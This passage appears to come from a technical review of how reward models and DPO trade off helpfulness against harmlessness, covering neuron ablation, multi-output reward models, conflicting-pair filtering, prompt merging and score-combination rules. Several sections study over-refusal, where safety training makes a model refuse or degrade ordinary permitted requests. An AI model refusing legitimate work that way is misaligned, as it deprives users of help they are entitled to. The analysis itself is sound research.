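To measure how much of the specialists' ability survives joint training, Tanwar and Atanasova define behavioural retention. Let C_help, C_harm and C_mixed be the sets of test items that each model gets right. Then

retention = |C_mixed ∩ (C_help ∪ C_harm)| / |C_help ∪ C_harm|,

or the share of items solved by at least one specialist that the mixed model also solves. It averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tests and 0.6225 on harmlessness tests. Retention was 0.96 on the hard AlpacaEval pairs and 0.87 on offensive requests, but only 0.24 on LLMBar's "neighbor" pairs and 0.25 on Focus, which tests whether a model can pick out the answer that stays on topic. The researchers conclude that broad habits survive joint training while finer distinctions are lost.

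Retention is hard to interpret because it counts lucky answers. Suppose all three models guess on a test with two options. At least one specialist is right on 75% of the items, and the mixed model is right on half of those, so retention is 0.5 even though the specialists have learned nothing. With four options, guessing would give 0.25, which is almost exactly the retention on Focus, where the helpfulness specialist scored 21% and the mixed model 19%.

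If the mixed model's successes are unrelated to the specialists', its retention equals its accuracy. The two are close on many tests: 0.24 and 21% on the "neighbor" pairs, 0.43 and 42% on dangerous requests, and 0.87 and 87% on offensive ones. Retention therefore adds little to the accuracy figures. On LLMBar, most of the answers that the mixed model failed to "retain" came from the harmlessness specialist, whose success there may have been a by-product of giving helpful-looking text low scores.

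The mixed models' scores were also closer to zero than the specialists', even when the mixed models ranked a pair correctly. Tanwar and Atanasova describe this as weaker calibration, but they didn't measure whether a score gap predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring answer, which calibration depends on. Because two standards can disagree about which answer is better, a model trained on both should be less certain, and the smaller gaps may be more accurate.

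Smaller reward gaps still affect the policy. In the exact solution for KL-penalised training, halving every gap has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy moves less from the reference policy. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which would cancel the shrinkage if it were uniform, but not if it affected some kinds of prompt more than others.

### Which neurons matter?

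Tanwar and Atanasova then looked inside the models. Each layer of a language model contains a block of units called neurons, and each neuron has an activation, a number that says how strongly it responds to the text. The researchers scored neuron j in layer l by its average activation over a dataset D:

s(j, l) = average over x in D of a(j, l, x).

They ran each specialist on the data for its own objective and selected the top 10% of neurons, most of them in the later layers. They then set those neurons' activations to zero (zero ablation) and repeated the tests. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on those neurons, at least in its normal state.

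The harmlessness specialist lost about 12 points on harmlessness tests, and the helpfulness specialist lost about 7 on helpfulness tests. Removing the helpfulness neurons also raised the helpfulness specialist's accuracy on harmlessness tests by about 5 points. Tanwar and Atanasova infer that these neurons promote their own objective and suppress the other.

The detailed results suggest a simpler explanation, that removing the neurons made the scores more random. On XSTest, the helpfulness specialist's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 27.5% on unsafe prompts and fell from 91.4% to 70.1% on safe ones. The harmlessness specialist's fell from 98.7% to 71.2% on unsafe prompts and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% on safe ones. Across the eight harmlessness tests, all 16 changes in the two specialists' accuracy were towards chance. More random scores would make a specialist that had been wrong nearly every time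 appear to improve. The neurons clearly matter, since removing random ones did less harm, but these results don't show that they suppress anything.

The results also depend on how neurons are removed. Zero may be far from a strongly active neuron's usual value, so zero ablation can give later layers input unlike any they received in training. The researchers also tried mean ablation, which replaces each activation with its average, but rejected it because the results varied too much. Under mean ablation, the three harmlessness specialists built on GPT-2 scored 73 to 79% on HH-RLHF comparisons, no worse than the 70 to 72% reported for the intact models. There are also large differences between models that can't be seen in the averages. Zero ablation lowered scores on harmlessness tests by about 24 points for the harmlessness specialist built on SmolLM2-1.7B, but not at all for the one built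 on GPT-2 large.

### Do the objectives compete for the same neurons?

The two specialists' sets of neurons overlapped by about 50%, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. Random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer overlapped by 30%. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the objectives share more neurons than chance would explain. Some of the overlap may come from the pre-trained model that both specialists started from, since a neuron that responds strongly to almost any conversation would appear in both sets. Comparing the sets with the neurons that were most active before reward training would show how much of the overlap already existed.

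The researchers next ablated three groups of neurons in the mixed model.

| Neurons set to zero | Harmlessness tests | Helpfulness tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by both specialists | −10.0 points | −4.4 points |
| Harmlessness specialist only | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Helpfulness specialist only | 0.0 | −0.8 |

Removing the shared neurons did by far the most damage. The groups probably differ in size. If each list contains 10% of all neurons and the overlap is 50%, then 6.7% are shared and 3.3% belong to each specialist alone. According to the paper, however, the shared neurons make up under 5%, which doesn't fit an overlap of 50% measured this way. Size alone is unlikely to explain an eightfold difference on harmlessness tests, but the shared neurons may also be the most active ones.

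Removing the harmlessness-only neurons had a small average effect because gains on some tests offset losses on others. Accuracy rose by 9.7 points on RM-Bench's safe prompts and by 6.2 on XSTest's, but fell by 1.7 to 5.9 points on the six tests that mostly reward refusal. Only about half of the scores moved away from chance, but all eight changes are consistent with the mixed model favouring answers over refusals more than before, as it would if these neurons had been pushing it towards refusals. Removing the shared neurons mostly made the model more random. The harmlessness-only neurons, which the paper treats as unimportant, therefore provide the best evidence of neurons with a specific role.

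In the final experiment, activation patching, the researchers ran a specialist on a test item, copied the activations of chosen neurons into the mixed model and checked how the mixed model's accuracy changed. They did this once with each specialist. The result scored +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions and 0 if there was no effect.

On harmlessness tests, the average was −0.50 for shared neurons, compared with +0.375 for random neurons. It was +0.375 for neurons unique to one specialist, compared with 0 for random ones. On helpfulness tests, all the averages were between −0.04 and +0.09. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the shared neurons hold incompatible representations and that competition over these neurons causes much of the mixed model's poor performance.

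The first half of that conclusion has some support, but only on harmlessness tests, and the score counts a shift of a tenth of a point the same as a shift of 20 points. The experiment doesn't establish the second half. The specialists prefer opposite answers on most harmlessness tests, so copying any neurons that carry those preferences should push the mixed model in opposite directions. This could happen even if the mixed model had learned to use the same neurons one way for innocent requests and another way for hostile ones. To show that competition lowers accuracy, someone would have to give each objective its own neurons and find that the mixed model improved.

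### Would larger models show the same competition?

The models' accuracy on HH-RLHF itself gives some idea of the effect of model size. The second column shows the average accuracy of the two specialists, each tested on its own part of the data.

| Starting model | Specialists | Mixed | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 70.5% | 64.4% | 6.1 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 72.5% | 68.5% | 4.0 |
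| SmolLM2-1.7B | 74.1% | 73.2% | 1.0 |
| GPT-2 small | 69.7% | 64.9% | 4.8 |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.7% | 68.2% | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 70.6% | 64.7% | 5.9 |

In SmolLM2, the mixed model had almost caught up at 1.7 billion parameters. GPT-2 shows no such trend, though the mixed model's results for GPT-2 large varied much more between seeds than the others. The shrinking gap in SmolLM2 agrees with Bai and colleagues' finding that putting more weight on harmlessness reduced helpfulness accuracy much less in large reward models than in small ones.

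A lack of information could explain part of the gap. The mixed model has to infer from the conversation which standard applies, whereas a specialist receives comparisons that someone has already sorted. Larger models seem better at this inference. Bai and colleagues measured how unusual a prompt's internal activations were compared with those of helpfulness prompts. In their 52-billion-parameter model, a random harmlessness prompt scored as more unusual than a random helpfulness prompt about 85% of the time, and 94% of the time after they supplied ten harmful examples. With the same ten examples, the figure for a 13-million-parameter model was 86%.

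The ablation results also fit poorly with the idea that competition for neurons causes the gap. Removing the most active neurons from the mixed SmolLM2-1.7B model lowered its score on harmlessness tests by 28 points, compared with 10 for the 135-million-parameter version. The larger model depended more on these neurons, yet joint training reduced its performance less. This is only a hint, because a more accurate model's score can fall further after any damage. Bai and colleagues didn't examine individual neurons, so we don't know whether the same competition exists in large reward models without doing harm, or never arises.

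### A separate output for each dimension

Tanwar and Atanasova's models all had to combine both standards into one number. A reward model can instead have a separate output for each dimension. *HelpSteer* (2023) provided data for this: contractors rated individual responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The number of ratings grows linearly with the number of responses, while the number of comparisons needed to cover every pair grows quadratically. *HelpSteer2* (2024) used scales from 0 to 4 with a written standard for each level, so a rater could mark a response as useful but partly wrong.

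ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built from an 8-billion-parameter reward model, has 19 outputs. Each is a weighted sum of the same internal features. A small gating network reads the prompt and assigns the outputs weights that sum to one, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. The final score is

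R = g1(x) r1′ + ... + g19(x) r19′, where rk′ = rk − λk r_verbosity.

ArmoRM corrects its outputs for verbosity because most of them were strongly correlated with it. Each λ is set so that the corrected output has no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the single-score model it started from, but it was also trained on additional data.

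Separate outputs show which dimension lowered a response's total score, but an output can measure something other than its label, as the correlation with verbosity shows. In *Multi-Head ProbeRM*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested for this in a model with outputs for accuracy, compliance, clarity, coverage and fidelity. They took 200 good responses and made five versions of each, degrading a different quality in each version. The matching output always fell most, but degrading clarity lowered the compliance score by 0.858, almost as much as the clarity score, which fell by 0.929. A developer who saw both scores fall would struggle to tell which quality had got worse.

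Separate outputs may also change how a model works internally. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with Skywork, a single-output reward model of the same size. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the score on each of four dimensions. Between dimensions, the lists overlapped by 82 to 100% in Skywork and by 43 to 67% in ArmoRM. He found no dimensions with opposed internal directions in either model. The models also differ in their training data, which weakens the comparison. So does his finding that, on the few pairs he checked, a component's contribution didn't predict how much the score changed when he replaced its activations.

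### Why a shared network can still interfere

Let f be the vector of features that the network computes for a response, and let output k be w_k · f. If e_k is the slope of objective k's loss with respect to its score, that objective's gradient on the features is e_k w_k. For two objectives, the inner product of these gradients is

e1 e2 (w1 · w2).

With one output, w1 and w2 are the same vector. Whenever one label pushes the score up and the other pushes it down, e1 and e2 have opposite signs, so the gradients oppose each other. With separate outputs, w1 and w2 can be perpendicular, which makes the inner product zero even if the labels disagree.

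But the features depend on parameters that both objectives share. If J is the matrix of slopes of the features with respect to those parameters, the inner product of the parameter gradients is

e1 e2 (w1ᵀ J Jᵀ w2),

which can be negative even when w1 and w2 are perpendicular. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) uses a negative inner product as its definition of gradient conflict. In policies trained on several subject areas, it found that the frequency and size of such conflicts varied considerably between parts of the network.

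ArmoRM and ProbeRM keep their outputs from interfering with one another during training by freezing the shared network and training only the parts added on top of it. The outputs can therefore use only features that the network already computes. Both networks had previously learned from single preference labels, so any compromise made at that stage remains. In ProbeRM, five outputs had slightly higher average ranking accuracy than one output trained on the mean of the same five ratings, at 66.0% against 65.9% with 4 billion parameters and 68.1% against 67.0% with 8 billion.

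When the shared network is also trained, the effect depends on how well the objectives agree. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained an overall preference output and several attribute outputs together. On a 2-billion-parameter model, this raised the preference output's RewardBench average from 68.2 to 72.8 and the attribute outputs' from 50.6 to 63.6. Each output benefited from the other's data as well as from the shared features. Their proof that joint training helps both assumes that the attribute ratings are, on the whole, positively correlated with overall preference. Helpfulness and harmlessness may not meet this condition on borderline requests. Training on several attributes doesn't always help even when they are related. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a 70-billion-parameter model trained on helpfulness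 ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, against 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes.

*Pragma-VL* (2026) is the closest test of separate outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness. It compared reward models with different output designs by using them to train a 7-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. With a single-output reward model, the trained policy performed far worse than it had before training. A reward model that first learned the two dimensions and then a fixed rule for combining them brought only marginal gains, and one with parallel outputs did best. *Pragma-VL* suggests that the single-output reward model may have failed to learn at all, so the result is little evidence of how much a working one would lose by combining the two objectives.

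## Does the conflict come from the objectives or from the training data?

A policy learns about its objectives only from examples, so the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may come from the examples that trainers chose. Some researchers trace the conflict to individual preference pairs and remove those pairs. Others trace it to prompts that let a response show only one quality, and rewrite those prompts. But Vu and colleagues found that policies did worse when trainers left out conflicting pairs.

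### Training on pairs where the objectives agree

*Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) samples responses and builds a new preference dataset using only pairs where the objectives agree on which response is better. When training for helpfulness and harmlessness, using this dataset instead of the original improved the harmless rate and the helpfulness win rate by an average of 13.37%.

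The DPO gradient on a pair, (q − Y)∇m, shows why this should help. (As before, q is the policy's current preference for the first response, and m is the expression inside σ in the DPO loss.) With labels Y1 and Y2 from two objectives, the inner product of the gradients is

(q − Y1)(q − Y2) ‖∇m‖².

If the labels agree, the dot product of the two loss gradients is a square and can't be negative, so a small step that lowers one objective's loss on the pair doesn't raise the other's. If they disagree, the dot product equals −q(1 − q)‖∇m‖², which is most negative at q = 0.5, where training starts. This argument covers one small step on one pair and assumes that the labels are right. It doesn't guarantee the same result for other prompts or for responses the policy writes later.

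Filtering can also remove the comparisons that bear on a difficult decision. In the toothache example, the four answers (dosing, referral, combined and vague) form six pairs, and only two pass the filter: combined over vague and referral over vague. A policy trained on those pairs would learn to avoid vague answers. It would learn nothing about whether to give doses, because the dosing answer appears in neither pair, and nothing about choosing between the referral and combined answers.

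### Raising the share of conflicting pairs

In *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) directly varied the share of training pairs in which the objectives conflicted. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on equal-sized sets with 0, 30, 60 or 90% conflicting pairs, either for helpfulness and harmlessness (on the BeaverTails dataset) or for correctness and verbosity (on HelpSteer). As the share rose, the Pareto front moved down on both datasets and with both training methods they tried. The drop was larger for helpfulness and harmlessness.

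DPO soups trains a separate model for each objective and then averages their parameters. On a conflicting pair, the two models learn opposite preferences, so averaging tends to cancel what they learned. At 90% conflict, the method's Pareto front was close to the model's performance before any preference training.

Li and colleagues also found that less conflict narrowed the range of trade-offs a developer could choose from, and they suggest that the data had become less versatile. A simpler explanation is that if two objectives agree on every pair, their training sets are identical, so the data contains only one objective. The subsets may also have differed in more than their labels, since a set with few conflicts probably contains fewer sensitive requests.

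In the full BeaverTails dataset, 53.83% of the pairs conflicted, which Li and colleagues read as a sign of strong conflict between the two goals. But if K objectives labelled pairs by tossing independent coins, the share of conflicting pairs would be

1 − 2^(1−K),

or 50% for two objectives and 94% for five. Helpfulness and harmlessness therefore conflicted in BeaverTails about as often as two unrelated qualities would. They may still be firmly opposed on some prompts and agree on others. In HelpSteer, the share was 11.86% with three objectives and 17.94% with five, so those qualities mostly go together.

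### Selecting data when each pair has one label

In many datasets nobody has labelled each pair on every objective. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, studied pairs that each carry a label for only one of κ aspects, such as truthfulness or instruction following. They train a small reward model for each aspect and use it to estimate what the other aspects would favour. If aspect k chose response y_w over y_l, the pair's preference divergence is

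PD = −Σ over k′ ≠ k of [r_k′(y_w) − r_k′(y_l)].

A negative value means that the other aspects, taken together, support the label. The formula comes from training on the average of all κ rewards. The reward for aspect k equals κ times that average minus the other rewards, and putting this into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

−log σ(κm + PD).

At the start of training, m = 0, so a pair with a divergence of 1 has a weight of 0.27 and a pair with a divergence of −1 has a weight of 0.73. Trainers can use this adjusted loss on the whole dataset, or keep only the pairs with the lowest divergence and train on them with ordinary DPO.

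The researchers compared both options on versions of the UltraFeedback dataset with different levels of conflict. The table shows how often the trained Llama-3.1-8B's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, after correcting for answer length.

| Training data and loss | 10% conflict | 30% conflict |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, ordinary DPO | 21.14% | 16.44% |
| All pairs, adjusted loss | 24.73% | 20.99% |
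| Random 30% of pairs, ordinary DPO | 19.56% | 18.82% |
| 30% with the lowest divergence, ordinary DPO | 26.11% | 24.71% |

Selection did best and remained effective as conflict increased. But the adjusted loss, which kept every pair, recovered 72% of the gain from selection at the lower level of conflict and 55% at the higher. Much of the harm therefore came from how ordinary DPO used the conflicting labels. Some of the remaining gain may have little to do with conflict, because the pairs with the lowest divergence are also those in which one response is clearly better.

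Training on the pairs with the highest divergence made the model worse than it had been before preference training. This isn't surprising, since the rejected response in those pairs scored higher on most aspects. The policy received one label per pair, without the aspect it came from, and learned to write answers that were worse by most standards.

These results can't show whether helpfulness and harmlessness conflict by nature. Zhang and colleagues state in their definition that the conflicts they study come mainly from poor data rather than inherent trade-offs, and the aspects in UltraFeedback are compatible. They also report only overall win rates, so a loss on one aspect could have gone unnoticed.

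### Prompts that allow only one quality

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, look for the cause of the conflict in the prompts. A model cannot be both helpful and safe when asked for bomb-making instructions, however many answers it generates.

They began with Llama-3-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model, and trained it with DPO on safety prompts, helpfulness prompts or both. The harmless rate is the share of responses to harmful requests from AdvBench that a safety classifier labels safe. The helpful win rate is measured on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, with the starting model set at 50%. Sequential training finishes one objective before starting the other, while simultaneous training mixes the two datasets. For the last six rows, the researchers sampled 16, 32 or 64 answers per prompt and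 built the training pairs from them.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.73 | 50.00 | 48.37 |
| Safety only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| Helpfulness only | 30.00 | 68.32 | 49.16 |
| Sequential, 16 samples | 99.81 | 39.56 | 69.69 |
| Sequential, 32 samples | 97.88 | 34.40 | 66.14 |
| Sequential, 64 samples | 97.50 | 46.39 | 71.95 |
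| Simultaneous, 16 samples | 99.52 | 54.41 | 76.97 |
| Simultaneous, 32 samples | 99.61 | 53.04 | 76.33 |
| Simultaneous, 64 samples | 99.42 | 54.33 | 76.88 |

(For 32 samples, the averages here follow from the two rates. The paper prints 63.14 and 76.43.)

Helpfulness training barely changed the average, from 48.37 to 49.16, although it made the model much more helpful and much easier to misuse. Safety training had the opposite effect on helpfulness and misuse, and it raised the average far more only because the harmless rate had more room to rise.

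Simultaneous training kept helpfulness slightly above its starting level, while every sequential run ended below it. During the second stage of a sequential run, no example penalises the policy for forgetting what it learned in the first. However, the advantage of simultaneous training didn't carry over to another dataset. When the helpfulness data came from UltraFeedback and the researchers used ordinary DPO, they got these results.

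| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 56.15 | 71.05 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 56.53 | 72.29 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 75.07 | 62.36 |

Here simultaneous training did no better than training on safety first. In the two sequential runs, each objective did better when it came last. So the choice between sequential and simultaneous training seems to matter less than the data and the order of the objectives. Huang and colleagues report one figure for each setup and don't estimate how much results would vary across repeated runs.

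### Why more samples didn't help

The number of samples made little difference to simultaneous training and had no consistent effect on sequential training. From each set of samples, the researchers chose the safe answer with the highest reward and rejected the unsafe answer with the lowest, so more samples should have given them better safe answers to choose from.

Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts had set a limit. On safety prompts, more than 30% of the model's answers received the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5, and this share hardly changed between 16 and 64 samples. But drawing more samples from the same model shouldn't change the share of poor answers. It changes the chance of finding a rare good one. If 1% of answers were both safe and very helpful, the chance of getting at least one would be

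1 − 0.99^N,

or 15% with 16 samples and 47% with 64. A stable distribution of scores therefore doesn't show that such answers were missing. The flat results after training are better evidence that extra samples added little of use.

The scoring rules also created part of the limit. The researchers told the helpfulness judge not to penalise an answer for being illegal, unethical or dangerous. Under that rule, a refusal to explain how to build a bomb can't score as fully helpful, so no sampling method could find an answer that scores best on both objectives.

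### Joining a harmful request to a harmless one

The researchers' remedy, Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation (MORA), changes the prompts by joining each safety prompt on which the model's answers average below 3.5 for helpfulness to an unrelated harmless request. One example combines a request to get a neighbour's legally parked car towed with a question about cognitive behavioural therapy. A language model writes four versions of each combined prompt, and the policy answers each version eight times. The researchers discard versions whose answers are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, they keep the version with the largest reward gap between its best safe answer and its worst unsafe answer, and use those two answers as the training pair.

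Suppose helpfulness is the share of requests that an answer fulfils, and harmlessness is 1 if the answer leaves out the harmful part and 0 otherwise. For the harmful request alone, compliance scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and refusal scores the reverse, so they tie if both objectives have equal weight. The combined prompt has four possible answers, because the model can fulfil or refuse each of the two requests.

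| Parts answered | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Harmless part only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Harmful part only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The policy now learns to refuse only the harmful part, because that answer is as safe as refusing everything and more helpful. Answering both parts is still the most helpful option and still unsafe, so the original conflict remains alongside an easier comparison that the policy can learn from.

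Huang and colleagues replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these examples. When they trained on these and UltraFeedback simultaneously, the harmless rate reached 96.54 and the helpful win rate 79.13. Ordinary DPO had a harmless rate of 56.15 and a helpful win rate of 71.05, while the two best competing methods had harmless rates of about 95 and helpful win rates of about 70. MORA's helpful win rate was also slightly higher than the 77.23 of a policy trained only on UltraFeedback's helpfulness data.

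In a sequential test that added truthfulness as an objective, MORA scored 99.71 for harmlessness, 76.64 for helpfulness and 72.53 for truthfulness. The best earlier method scored 87.30, 71.57 and 66.58. The researchers describe MORA as robust to training order, but that holds only for harmlessness. Training on safety last lowered the helpful win rate from 73.23 to 64.38, almost as much as with ordinary DPO.

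Joining the requests may not account for all of the improvement. The researchers used Llama-Guard-3-8B both to sort the training answers into safe and unsafe and to measure the final harmless rate. In simultaneous training, policies trained on similarly selected answers to the original prompts had already reached harmless rates above 99. The gain in helpfulness is more likely to come from the new prompts. As the researchers added up to 5,000 of them to a fixed set of safety data, the helpful win rate rose steadily to about 73. But each new prompt also included an ordinary question, and the researchers didn't test adding the same questions separately.

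MORA largely replaces the hard case with an easier one. Its instructions for combining prompts require two independent actions, which the model can treat separately. The person with toothache asks for only one thing, and the dosing information that helps them might also harm them, so the model can't answer a harmless part and refuse the rest. Neither AdvBench nor AlpacaEval tests many requests of this kind, so the results don't show how a policy trained with MORA would handle them.

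### Keeping the conflicting pairs

Vu and colleagues took the opposite approach and let their method, OGC-DPO, choose conflicting pairs whenever it predicted that they would be informative. The method selects which pairs to label and on which objective. In each of six rounds, the policy answered each of 1,000 prompts three times, which gave 3,000 pairs, and the method obtained 300 labels from reward models.

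After a random first round, the method prioritises labels that are likely to contradict the policy, which is why it selects so many conflicting pairs. It also prioritises labels whose gradients differ from those already collected for the same objective. A label's expected effect on the policy is proportional to |q − p_k|, where p_k is the estimated probability that the first response is better on objective k. If p_k is 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, at least one difference is 0.35 or more, whatever q is.

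To test whether the conflicting pairs were useful, the researchers excluded them and spent the same budget on other pairs. Average reward fell in all nine combinations of three models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and three datasets. The drops were largest for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and small elsewhere. If exclusion made no difference and the nine settings were independent, the probability of nine falls would be 1 in 512, but the settings share models and reward models.

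The result shows that discarding every conflicting pair can be wasteful, but the reason is less certain. Excluding these pairs removed many of the labels with the largest expected effect, so the policy may have learned less in six rounds. A comparison with equally surprising pairs that had no conflict would show whether the conflict itself mattered. The ablation results also include only the average reward, which could have fallen because of a drop in just one dimension.

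Vu and colleagues distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones. In their informative example, a user asks how to build a phishing website. One response refuses but offers help with a lawful site, and the other only refuses. The response that offers help scores 16.87 higher for helpfulness and 6.19 lower for harmlessness, and a policy can learn something useful from this difference. In the uninformative example, two refusals to reveal a senator's home address end with the same sentence. One scores 0.25 higher for helpfulness and 2.69 lower for harmlessness, and the reward model would label it as the more helpful one only 56% of the time. The researchers picked these examples from the answers of trained policies, and they didn't train on the two kinds of conflict separately.

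### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result.

| Study | Use of conflicting labels | Training data | Outcome | Effect of fewer conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Separate targets, merged in the parameters or the loss | Subsets of equal size | Reward on each dimension | Better front, narrower range |
| Zhang and colleagues | One label per pair, all pooled | 30% of a large dataset | Overall win rate | Better |
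| Vu and colleagues | One loss per objective, gradients combined | 1,800 chosen labels | Average reward | Worse |

The training method is the most likely explanation. When a trainer pools labels without recording the objective, a conflicting label acts like noise, as in the vote on the borderline request. Vu and colleagues kept the objectives separate and combined their gradients using a technique from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) that searches for an update that improves the objectives together. No such update exists for a single pair with contradictory labels, so the technique can help only by drawing on other pairs in the batch. OGC-DPO may also acquire only one of the two labels, in which case the policy is never trained on the contradiction.

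A shortage of data is a weaker explanation. Even if 80% of the 3,000 pairs in a round had conflicted, the remaining 600 would have offered 3,000 possible labels on a dataset with five objectives, ten times the budget. The filtered version had enough pairs, but the policy had less to learn from them.

The results also depend on how each study measured outcomes. In OGC-DPO, the same reward models supplied the labels and the final scores, so keeping conflicting pairs may partly have helped the policy score well on those particular models. An overall win rate on general instructions would barely change if the policy handled dangerous requests differently. None of these studies ran the decisive experiment, which would keep or remove the same conflicting pairs under both kinds of training and score each dimension separately.

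### Which conflicts are avoidable?

Much of the damage in Huang and colleagues' first table was avoidable in principle. AdvBench and AlpacaEval contain different prompts, so a policy could refuse every AdvBench request and still answer every AlpacaEval one. Safety training lowered the helpful win rate on ordinary instructions from 50.00 to 35.90, although harmlessness did not require this loss. The loss is a side effect of training on one kind of prompt, and better data or a more capable model may prevent it.

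Conflict within a single request is harder to judge, because it depends on which answers are available. One way to measure it is to take the best score on each dimension, r_k*, and find the answer whose largest shortfall is smallest:

sacrifice = min over y of max over k of [r_k* − r_k(y)].

This measure is zero if one answer is best on every dimension. If the toothache question has only the dosing and referral answers, the measure is 1.5, the helpfulness lost by choosing the referral. Adding the combined answer lowers it to 0.3, so most of the apparent conflict came from the lack of that answer, but some remains. The measure makes sense only if the dimensions have comparable scales.

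Li and colleagues tried to supply these missing answers by having 7-billion-parameter models write new responses, criticise and revise them, and keep only those they estimated to be better than both originals on every objective. On HelpSteer, the new responses scored higher on both correctness and verbosity. On BeaverTails, they were much more harmless, but their average helpfulness was 0.4 lower than that of the originals labelled more helpful. Training on them still improved the policy's helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, by averages of 2.1 and 3.0. A stronger model might have written responses that closed the helpfulness gap, so the gap is an upper estimate of the unavoidable conflict in those requests.

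Some apparent sacrifices are probably errors in the scores. Offering a would-be phisher help with a lawful website seems harmless, yet the reward model scored the bare refusal 6.19 points higher. A better harmlessness score might remove that conflict without changing the answers.

The request for the senator's address is different because no response can both reveal the address and withhold it. The response that gave an address scored 10.09 higher for helpfulness than a refusal and 45.38 lower for harmlessness. If helpfulness means giving users what they ask for, any answer to that request sacrifices some helpfulness or some harmlessness, and the developer has to decide which.

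## How does the rule for combining signals change the result?

When no answer is best on every dimension, the developer has to choose what to give up, and does so through the rule for combining the scores. A policy trained on the same scores can learn to alternate between extreme answers under one rule and to give a compromise under another.

### Three responses under three rules

Suppose a policy can answer a borderline request in three ways.

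| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Equal-weight sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Refuse | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

As with the earlier answers that scored (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5), no weighted sum puts the compromise first, but ranking answers by their lower score or by the product of their two scores does.

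If the reference policy gives the three responses equally often and β = 0.1, training on the equal-weight sum produces a policy that complies 42% of the time, refuses 42% and compromises 16%. Using the product instead raises the share of compromises to 71%, and using the minimum raises it to 96%.

Products and minimums, unlike weighted sums, require each score to have a meaningful zero point. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on gaps between scores, so a harmlessness model that adds 1 to every score fits the comparisons just as well. This shift doesn't change a weighted sum's ranking, but the three responses would now score (1, 1), (0, 2) and (0.4, 1.4), and complying would come first under both the product and the minimum. To use either rule, a developer needs scores with a fixed zero, such as grades from 0 to 1 against a written standard.

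### Averages over random policies

Textbooks often warn that weighted sums can't find the parts of a Pareto front that curve inwards. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) confirmed this in small simulated environments, where Q-learning with weighted sums missed such solutions even with 11 sets of weights. The warning doesn't fully apply to policies that choose at random, as language models do.

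For a single prompt, a policy's average score vector is the sum over all responses y of π(y) r(y), the probability of y times its score vector. If policy A averages a and policy B averages b, a policy that follows A with probability α and B otherwise averages αa + (1 − α)b. Every point on the line between two achievable averages is therefore achievable, so the set of achievable averages is convex. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning: Convexity, Stationarity and Pareto Optimality* (Lu, Herman and Yu, 2023) proves that the set is also convex for tasks with many steps. Because a convex set has no inward curves, every Pareto-optimal average maximises some weighted sum of the scores.

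On this view, the compromise isn't on the Pareto front, because tossing a coin between complying and refusing does better, with an average score of (0.5, 0.5). The front can curve inward again if each policy must always give the same response to a prompt. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) concluded that the full Pareto front is needed only when policies are deterministic and the utility function is nonlinear.

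In practice, weighted sums still tend to produce extremes. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, give an example with two actions that score (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal weights every mixture of the two ties, and at any other weights the best policy always takes the same action. They prefer the Tchebycheff rule, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable averages:

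max over i of λ_i (V_i* − V_i).

Here V_i is the policy's average on dimension i, V_i* is the highest average possible and λ_i is the weight. The paper also adds a tiny constant to each shortfall. In its example, the best policy takes the second action with probability λ1, so the developer can choose any mixture by setting the weight.

Lu, Herman and Yu address this by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, which makes the best policy unique and lets it change gradually with the weights. The KL penalty has a similar effect in RLHF. With β = 0.1 and a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness, the policy in the first example complies 79% of the time and gives each of the other two responses 11% of the time.

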